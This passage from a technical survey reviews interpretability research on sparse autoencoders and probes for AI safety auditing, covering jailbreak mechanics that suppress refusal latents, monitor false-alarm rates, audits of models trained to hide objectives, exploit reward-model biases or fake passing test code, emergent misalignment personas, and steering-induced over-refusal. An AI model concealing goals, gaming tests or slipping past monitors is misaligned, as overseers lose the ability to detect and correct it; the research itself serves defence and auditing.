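where Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on input i and N is the number of inputs in the batch. A higher t puts more weight on the worst inputs. For four inputs with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is 3.7 when t is 1 and 4.9 when t is 10. An SAE can therefore no longer do well by ignoring one difficult input among many easy ones.

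On a very small language model, this reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. Some latents became broader, so they detected more instances of a concept but gave less precise control over it. That could be a good trade for an auditor who cares more about detecting a concept than explaining it.

However, tilting can only help with concepts present in the training text, and the search for similar passages needs a seed. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed can produce a dictionary that misses relevant concepts. Their approach is therefore most useful when an auditor knows the subject but not every concept within it. An auditor worried about fraud could supply a few examples and might find latents for kinds of fraud that the examples didn't include.

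### Gaps in general latents

A sparse decomposition can also miss a common concept on some inputs. For example, an "animal" latent may fail to fire on some text about snakes because a "snake" latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

Suppose "dishonesty" points along (1, 0), "forged invoice" points along (0, 1), and a forged invoice always involves dishonesty. Any input with a forged invoice then produces (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct this perfectly with both latents at strength 1, for a total of 2, or with a single latent along (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. Training for sparsity favours the single latent because its total is lower. The "dishonesty" latent then activates on every other kind of dishonesty but does not activate on forged invoices.

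Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with an SAE that had four latents and four artificial concepts, whose directions were at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one concept, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside a more general one, present on 25%. The general concept's latent stopped responding whenever the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general concept. The other two latents were unaffected. The usual explanations don't apply, because the dictionary was large enough, the directions didn't overlap and every concept was common.

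"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, a concept with an undisputed correct answer. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word, and a latent for the word "short" was active instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main "starts with S" latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other words, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the latent, the model became much less likely to name the right letter. Removing it had no significant effect if they first took out its component along the probe direction.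 So the model was using the absorbed "starts with S" concept from a latent that would be labelled "short".

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. No single latent matched the linear probe's accuracy. The absorption measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes their place.

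Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries, which is a problem because widening the dictionary is the obvious way to capture rare concepts. A wider dictionary has room for a "forged invoice" latent, but the "dishonesty" latent may then fail to activate on forged invoices. Absorption was also more common when fewer latents were active. With more active latents, the letter latents missed fewer words that began with their letter but responded to more words that began with other letters.

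This omission doesn't affect the standard scores, reconstruction error and substitution loss, because the concept is missing from the list of active latents but still present in the reconstruction. An auditor who has found a good general latent could therefore partly remedy the problem by monitoring the dot product of the reconstruction with that latent's direction, as well as the latent's activity. In the forged-invoice example, the dot product with the "dishonesty" direction is 1 even though the "dishonesty" latent is inactive. Overlapping directions would cause some false alarms.

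Researchers are also trying to change the dictionaries. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reviews several studies on artificial data. These studies generally found that ordinary SAEs can find the right directions in favourable conditions, but that absorption and splitting occur when concepts form a hierarchy. In one study, an encoder that chose its latents one at a time captured hierarchies that ordinary SAEs missed.

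*Tree SAE* (2026) instead learns general and specific latents as parents and children. The usual way to find such pairs is to check that the parent is active whenever the child is. But *Tree SAE* describes an unrelated latent that passed this check because the supposed parent was weakly active at the same time. The check can also miss true pairs because of absorption, which leaves the parent inactive exactly when the child has taken over its role. Comparing the latents' directions may work better. *HiPACE* (2026) reports that directions revealed a hierarchy that activity patterns did not show, as we might expect if the child's direction contains some of the parent's.

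It isn't clear how much absorption affects concepts such as deception. The evidence from real models comes from spelling, where the specific concept always implies the general one, since every occurrence of the token "short" starts with S. But a model may represent a forged invoice without representing dishonesty, for example when it summarises a court case. Absorption should be weaker if the general concept is often absent when the specific one is present, because the SAE would need a separate latent for the specific concept. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a "deception" latent has no gaps just because it responds correctly to most examples.

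### Latents that stay silent

Absorption leaves a latent inactive because another latent activates in its place. A latent can also be inactive because other latents suppress it. About 99% of latents are inactive on any one prompt, and most of these are irrelevant to it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, argue that some of the inactive latents are protective and would help the model refuse if they were not suppressed.

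Suppose a latent becomes active when its input exceeds 1. A harmful request contributes 3 to that input, but its fictional setting contributes −2.5, so the total is 0.5 and the latent stays inactive. A request for a soup recipe contributes 0, so the latent stays inactive then too. An auditor who reads only active latents can't distinguish the two cases, even though their inputs differ before the threshold is applied.

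Swain and Dutta studied five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. They report that under jailbreaks, suppression of their top-ranked protective latents rose two- to fourfold, and those latents' activity fell by as much as 80%. When they strengthened the suppressing latents without changing the prompt, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Strengthening the suppression of randomly chosen latents did not have this effect.

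Unlike in the earlier problems, the dictionary does contain the concept here. Auditors miss it because they read only active latents, so a wider dictionary wouldn't help. Measuring each latent's input before the threshold might help, but many irrelevant latents probably also have a positive input and some suppression. An auditor would need evidence that a particular latent affects refusal before treating its inactivity as a warning. The researchers also looked for latents that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have missed a protective latent that was suppressed on every prompt in their sample.

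Latents can also be inactive because the model uses them only when others stop working. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied which latents refusal depends on in two chat models. About two thirds or more of the latents they identified as critical were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter. They concluded that removing some latents had caused dormant ones to become active and take over, because refusals were much more likely to survive when the dormant ones were not removed too.

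This redundancy makes refusal more robust, but it complicates an audit. Removing an important latent may change nothing, because a backup replaces it. A list of the latents active during normal use wouldn't include the backup. Labels may not help find it either. Most of the critical latents in both models had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some had labels about harm or violence. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the text used to write the labels may partly explain this.

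The removals may also push activations into states that never occur naturally, and some dormant latents might respond only to those states. Their effect on refusal shows that they can act as backups in the experiment, but not how often the model relies on them in ordinary use. A separate 2026 study found that the residual can carry refusal-related information that the chosen latents miss.

### A marker that may not exist

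Failing to find a latent for a concept doesn't prove that the dictionary omitted it, because the model itself may not represent the concept. Kazei (2026) encountered this problem in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* when studying confabulation, meaning fluent, confident answers that are wrong. He put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and confabulated on 402. He then searched a Qwen-Scope dictionary of 32,768 latents for ones that distinguished the refusals from the wrong answers, using the activation just before the first word of each answer.

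One latent in the dictionary was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers. Kazei added its direction to the activation on 30 questions that the model had got wrong. At a high enough strength, the most likely first word changed in all 30 cases to one that opens a refusal, as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only about a third of the full answers were refusals, and forcing the model to begin with the opening words had the same effect. The latent seems to represent the opening phrase more than an awareness of not knowing the answer.

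The same search found no marker of confabulation. The latents most associated with wrong answers tracked the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of an attempted answer.

One explanation is that the dictionary missed the marker. It reconstructed only about half of the variance in these activations. Its developers also trained it on the base model, while Kazei studied the version trained as an assistant. He searched only one dictionary, at the model's last layer.

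Kazei prefers another explanation, that there was no marker to find. Some part of the model's state must lead it to refuse, because refusing is something the model does. But whether an answer is wrong depends on the world, and the model can produce a wrong answer without representing that it is wrong. If Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, it may confabulate simply by making the same attempt when it lacks the fact.

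Default behavior may differ between models. Kazei cites studies finding that Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse by default and that latents for familiar people or things suppress the refusal. Confabulation then happens when these latents wrongly suppress it. An auditor of such a model could look for familiarity latents that activate on unfamiliar names, even if no latent represents confabulation.

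We can distinguish the explanations by testing whether the activation predicts errors better than the question does. A probe may look accurate only because some questions are obviously harder than others, so it has to beat a classifier that sees only the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. The test should compare wrong answers with correct ones, because a probe that separates wrong answers from refusals may only be detecting refusal. An auditor would then repeat the test with the dictionary's latents:

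| What beats the question-only classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A single latent | The dictionary has a marker |
| Several latents together, but no single one | The dictionary spreads the information over many latents |
| The activation, but no combination of latents | The information is in the residual |
| None of these | The layer has no marker that a linear probe can find |

Kazei ran the probe on the full activations and compared it with four question-only classifiers. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers beat the best classifier by only 2.4 percentage points over all questions, and did 2.5 points worse than it on obscure ones. The probe that separated refusals from wrong answers beat its best competitor by 7.4 points. Pushing activations along the correctness direction didn't reliably make answers right or wrong. These results suggest that this model has no strong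 marker of confabulation.

Kazei's results on correctness are inconclusive. He reduced each activation to 16 principal components before fitting the probe, which could have removed a low-variance correctness signal. He reports that the results hold with up to 64 components, but that is still a small fraction of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. The correctness probe also worked best in the middle layers, while the dictionary covered only the last layer. Qwen-Scope includes dictionaries for the middle layers, so repeating the search there would be fairly easy.

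On questions from PopQA, a standard set of factual questions, the probe for correct answers beat the best question-only classifier by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. About 81% of the Llama probe's advantage remained when Kazei tested it on a different set of questions without refitting it, and about 83% remained when he left refusals out of the evaluation. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference between the models, because the larger Qwen3-4B reached only 5.8 points. Kazei points to Llama's training, which included examples that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

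Llama's activations therefore contain information about whether an answer will be correct. Kazei didn't search a dictionary of Llama's activations for it. If such a search found nothing, even among combinations of latents, the dictionary would probably have omitted the information.

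## Detecting known harms: decompositions against simple probes

For a harm that an overseer can already name and has examples of, one reliable classifier is enough. In most comparisons, a classifier built on a dictionary works no better than a linear probe fitted directly to the activations, and the probe doesn't require training a dictionary first. Dictionaries have sometimes done better, though, when researchers tried to change a model's behaviour.

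### Three probes on the same prompts

The most informative comparison fits three linear classifiers to the same labelled prompts and tests them on unfamiliar ones. The first classifier uses the raw activation x, the second uses the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and the third uses a few of the SAE's latents. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

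If a probe on raw activations outperforms one on SAE reconstructions, the SAE has discarded useful information. In the earlier chemistry example, the activation (1.7, 1.6) contained a weak harmful request, and an SAE limited to one latent reconstructed it as (1.38, 1.84). A harmless chemistry question with strength 2.3 has the same reconstruction, so no classifier that sees only the reconstructions could tell the two apart. A probe on the raw activations that computes 0.8 times the first entry minus 0.6 times the second gets 0.4 for the harmful request and 0 for the harmless question.

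If the probe on reconstructions works but the probe on a few latents fails, the information is still there but badly arranged. Let dᵢ be the direction of latent i, zᵢ its strength and b the decoder's offset. A linear probe with weights w then computes

w · x̂ = w · b + Σ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

So any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on all the latents, with weight w · dᵢ on latent i. A sparse probe sets nearly all its weights to zero, so it can do well only if a few latents are enough to track the concept.

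### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made all three comparisons on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even when a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing. They expected sparse probes to do best on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental correlations.

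The training prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put other harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and included harmless requests that sound harmful, as well as jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from training.

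The raw linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. A sparse probe using about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Probes on the reconstructions also did worse than the raw probe, by these amounts:

| Dictionary | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
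|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, the probe on the original dictionary's reconstructions misranked about 5% of pairs of unfamiliar prompts, and the raw probe about 0.1%. The loss was very small on familiar prompts. Perhaps the SAE kept cues that worked only on the training datasets and dropped part of the signal that carries over to new ones. It may also have reconstructed the unfamiliar prompts less accurately.

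The original dictionaries had not been trained on the chat model's own replies. Since dictionaries depend heavily on their training text, the researchers tried training new ones on chat data and continuing to train the existing ones on it. Both methods helped about equally, but closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the raw probe. The loss on reconstructions fell by only a fifth, so the chat data seems to have helped more by concentrating the concept in fewer latents than by recovering missing information. Adding the probe's training prompts to the dictionary's training data made no significant difference, though the experiment may have been too noisy to detect one.

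The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. While inspecting SAE latents, the researchers found a latent for question marks that separated the two training datasets, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before comparing the probes. If they hadn't, the linear probe might also have learned these differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

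Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. They say the probing results alone wouldn't have justified this, but other groups had also reported failures in using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them, and problems such as absorption were accumulating. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but suspect the field has put too much effort into them.

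### More than a hundred other tasks

A single task could have been a bad fit for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. Expecting an ordinary probe to win when it had plenty of good data, they also tried four harder conditions:

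- very few training examples, down to two
- one class much rarer than the other, down to 5% of examples
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language

The competing methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a decision-tree method and a small neural network, all of which used raw activations.

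With this many methods, an SAE probe will have the highest test score on some datasets by luck. The researchers therefore used separate validation data to select the best method for each dataset, then measured its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. In normal conditions, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also gave no overall benefit with few examples or unbalanced classes.

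Validation data isn't a reliable guide when its labels are wrong or the test data differs from it, so in those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and generally did worse on shifted data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs had seemed to win on some noisy datasets until Kantamneni and Engels stopped choosing methods by test score.

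A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English but only 0.64 on a French translation of the text, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Removing irrelevant latents from the probes recovered only a little of the accuracy lost on shifted data, so the main problem was that relevant latents didn't generalize. Newer SAE designs weren't significantly better than the original one.

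SAEs did have an advantage on a grammar dataset, where about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong. A latent for ungrammatical text classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression, probably because the SAE was trained without the labels, so their errors couldn't affect the latent. Over the whole dataset, though, the two were about equally accurate.

### Anthropic's more favourable result

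*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024) had reported better results for SAEs at detecting prompts about biological weapons. On translated or encoded prompts, a classifier built on SAE latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one built on raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The team called the work preliminary and considered raw activations a strong baseline.

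They had summarised each prompt by taking the highest value of each latent, and of each entry of the raw activation, across all tokens. This makes sense for latents, because a strong activation on any token can indicate that a concept is present. But individual entries of a raw activation usually have no clear meaning, and their highest values may come from different tokens, so the resulting vector can be one that the network never produced.

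Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger competitor, a probe that learns which tokens matter:

score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction that detects the concept. The second sum runs over every token s in the prompt, so the weights add up to 1.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when a new probe was added to the ordinary methods. Much of the earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from weak baselines, though biological weapons may also be one of the few subjects that suit SAEs. The new probe has since become a baseline for harmful-intent detectors, for example in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful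 Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026).

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that SAE classifiers outperformed probes on raw activations on safety-related datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* raises a similar concern about this comparison, because the SAE classifiers combined latents from many tokens while the raw probes used only one token.

Bricken and colleagues also tested the residual. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding information from the residual closed the gap, so the SAE had left out something useful. But the residual alone did about as well as the latents or the raw activations. They suggest that shrinkage left small traces of every latent in the residual. A probe that works on the residual therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary missed the concept, because the latents may contain it too.

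### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

In the comments on the DeepMind report, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probes don't test whether a dictionary is accurate or complete. He wouldn't necessarily expect such probes to generalise better even if the dictionary were perfect. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few meaningful concepts.

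A simple example supports him. Suppose harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is an equally weighted sum of 100 independent concepts with the same variance, and a perfect dictionary has a latent for each. A probe limited to 20 latents can capture only 20% of the sum's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. A probe on the raw activations can use all 100. The "living room" latent might also be accurate, since a model could well represent the English phrase separately from the French one.

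His objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, however. With a perfect dictionary, x̂ would equal x, and the probe would perform equally well on both for any prompt. With the DeepMind dictionaries, the probe performed worse on x̂ for unfamiliar prompts, so the dictionaries' errors mattered for this task. The loss was fairly small, and we can't determine from it how much of the sparse probes' failure came from missing information and how much from the concept needing many latents.

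One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the gap counts against SAEs either way, because detecting harmful intent is something people want to do. This is a good argument about usefulness, since an overseer with labelled examples should use the linear probe whatever the reason the dictionary did worse, but it is a weaker argument about whether the latents are the model's own concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model might have a concept close to the benchmark's harmful intent but not identical to it, and proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as refusals.

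Marks sees more promise in cases where people can name a concept but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts a person would believe. If the two answers match in all the labelled data, a probe can't learn to distinguish them. Someone who understands the latents might still be able to choose the right ones. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

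### Good rankings and false alarms

A linear probe with an AUC of 0.999 may still be unready for use as a monitor, because AUC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, and a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 4, but on new data harmless prompts score between 5 and 7 and harmful ones between 8 and 10. The monitor would flag every harmless prompt despite its perfect AUC.

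*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probe thresholds set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives another example, a deployed safety classifier with an AUC of 0.94. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught only 30% of harmful ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million prompts it would catch 30 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

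The same study found that 100 labelled examples of each class were enough to fit a harmful-intent direction in each of 12 models. But different ways of extracting the activations gave nearly perpendicular directions at the same layer, even though each direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. So a successful probe, like a well-labelled latent, doesn't identify the model's own concept of harm.

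Linear probes are still practical enough that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses them in safeguards designed for production. The probes check an answer as the model writes it, and the system averages their scores over consecutive tokens so that one stray high score doesn't flag the whole exchange.

### Changing behaviour through latents

Dictionaries might be more useful for intervention, because changing one concept's latent should leave the others alone. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They found a latent that increased refusals and held it at a strength of 10 or 12. For comparison, they also tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering:

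| | Unchanged model | Safety prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 56% | 29% | 43% | 33% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

At a steering strength of 12, the model refused most safe prompts, and its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It never refused the benchmark questions, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. The researchers also added the residual back after steering, which rules out poor reconstruction as the cause. The safety prompt stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks and barely reduced the model's abilities, but it was much less effective on single unsafe prompts.

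Side effects like these are common when researchers steer with one latent. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how consistent the effect was across texts and how many other latents changed, using 300 latents in each of four models. As with reconstruction errors, the effect depends on what the later layers are sensitive to, so steering along a direction that affects many later latents will change them all, even if the direction's label names a single concept. Duan could partly predict these side effects before steering, for example from how closely other latents' directions cluster around the chosen one. But the best predictor differed between models, and using these predictions to choose latents clearly improved both measures only in GPT-2 Small.

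In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) had more success by changing many latents. They compared a model's latents on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, then shifted those that differed consistently back towards their normal values. Across four models, this gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability than steering with an ordinary direction at the same layer. The advantage held for types of attack not used to choose the latents. Effective defence often required changing tens or hundreds of latents, and the main drawback was that the models followed instructions less well.

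They also added the residual back, which has an interesting consequence. If Δᵢ is the shift for latent i and α the overall strength, the new activation is

x̂ + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ + (x − x̂) = x + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ

The reconstruction cancels, leaving the original activation plus one fixed vector. The dictionary is needed only to choose that vector, so the model can then run without the dictionary. The defence can succeed even if the dictionary omits a lot.

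*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows how much such comparisons depend on the method the SAE is compared with. The researchers measured control by how well each method suppressed refusal, counting only replies that were both harmful and coherent. When both methods changed Gemma 2 9B's activations by the same total amount, the SAE produced harmful, coherent replies on 7 to 10 percentage points more prompts than ordinary steering.

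The SAE method changed one layer, while ordinary steering spread its change over all of them. When Luo and colleagues restricted ordinary steering to the same layer, it beat the SAE method by 3 to 29 points. The SAE method had a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 27B, but on those models they compared it only with steering at every layer.

The result for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, was misleading in a different way. After 1,600 latents were removed, one automatic judge rated 48% of the model's replies as harmful and coherent, but a second judge, which checked whether the reply carried out the request, put the figure at under 1%. The model's mathematics scores also collapsed, because the intervention had mostly damaged the model.

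Luo and colleagues also found that ordinary steering preserved general ability better than their SAE method when the aim was to *increase* refusal, which seems to conflict with the results of Assogba and colleagues. Layer choice can't explain the difference, because Assogba and colleagues compared methods at the same layer. A more likely explanation is how each team chose its latents. Luo and colleagues ranked them by similarity to the ordinary refusal direction, so their SAE method partly approximated ordinary steering. Assogba and colleagues selected latents that jailbreaks changed, and much of the advantage disappeared when they left out parts of that selection procedure.

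## Finding problems nobody has named: audits with decompositions

Linear probes can't search for harms that nobody has named. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries can, despite performing poorly on known concepts. They count a concept as unknown if the researcher can't specify it in advance, even if it turns out to be familiar.

One of their main examples is a study of news headlines by Movva, a co-author of the position paper, and others. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and used a language model to label them. Each label became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or asking a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

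An unreliable latent can still be useful in this kind of audit. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only 30% of surprising headlines. It would miss the other 70% if used as a detector, but researchers only need it to suggest surprise as a factor to test. They can then label every headline directly and test whether the surprising ones attract more readers, without using the latent again.

This check catches false leads, but it can't recover a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. The headline researchers could also use engagement figures to choose which latents to examine. An auditor looking for an unknown problem often has nothing comparable and has to guess which of perhaps millions of latents are suspicious.

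### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test the discovery position by hiding a problem in a model and asking someone else to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which they trained to exploit the biases of reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. In the second, it learned to act on 47 of these biases while concealing why.

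*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools helped in earlier audits by leading the auditor back to the incriminating training data.

Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them vary the tools. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked mostly as a way to search those documents.

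Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on general data. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate, whatever other tools the agent had. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases.

Searching the data worked much better. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could also search the data from later training, because it mostly looked there. A real model may have no such documents, so this success doesn't show that auditors don't need internal tools.

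### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model in 16 runs with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

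| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Adding an SAE made little difference for any type of model. The best tools needed no access to activations at all.

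SAEs seemed to help in one case. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. If the SAE had no effect, the nine successes would split at least this unevenly in its favour about 0.8% of the time. With 56 models, one such result could still be luck. The effect seems real, though, because in the runs, latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent did better on this model with three other tools, succeeding 14 or 15 times with each.

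In another case, the model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, which was the right area to investigate, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and coding. Peng and colleagues' argument depends on someone turning a lead into a hypothesis and testing it, and this agent often didn't. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may do better.

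The way they used the SAE may also have limited what they could find. They collected the 50 strongest latents at each token on 50 generic prompts, then discarded the tokens where the latents had no common theme. One of the hidden behaviours appears only when the model represents its task as generating training data for other models, so any latent for that behaviour would probably be inactive on generic prompts.

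### Personas behind emergent misalignment

A dictionary worked much better when researchers had something to compare. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents.

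They ran the SAE on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the model along each one and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these latents' directions made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several of the others represented sarcasm or satire. This suggests why narrow training has broad effects. A persona that gives bad advice makes the bad training answers more likely, so training strengthens the whole persona, including its other behaviour.

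The toxic persona latent also became more active in some models that the main evaluation scored at 0% for misalignment. This happened with only 5% bad fine-tuning data, whereas the evaluation detected misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The early rise could be a false alarm if the model never misbehaves, but a separate experiment makes the latent look more useful. A model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0%, yet the latent was more active in it, and other tests found the model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

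Wang and colleagues started with a known problem, so they checked how much of the search they could do without one. They ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 labels in a couple of hours, while reading a whole dictionary would take decades. But that person might dismiss a latent for sarcasm in fiction as harmless, and Wang and colleagues needed the 44 prompts to show that it wasn't.

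They acknowledge that this audit was fairly easy. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was probably one of the largest changes inside the model, whereas ordinary training changes far more at once.

Later studies support the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used the same kind of comparison on four open-weight models and found latents for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a persona subspace before training any misaligned model, which makes it more likely that the persona helps cause the misalignment and doesn't just describe it.

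The same paper cites evidence that separately trained misaligned models shift in nearly the same direction. A simple difference in activations might therefore reveal much of the change without a dictionary, although that difference would be unlabeled. Wang and colleagues report that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did.

### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a written description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for several Claude models from two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

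E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) the text and R the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

Before this, both copies trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. Without that step, the verbaliser produced nonsense. Training on the summaries alone brought the variance explained to about 30–40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 60–80%.

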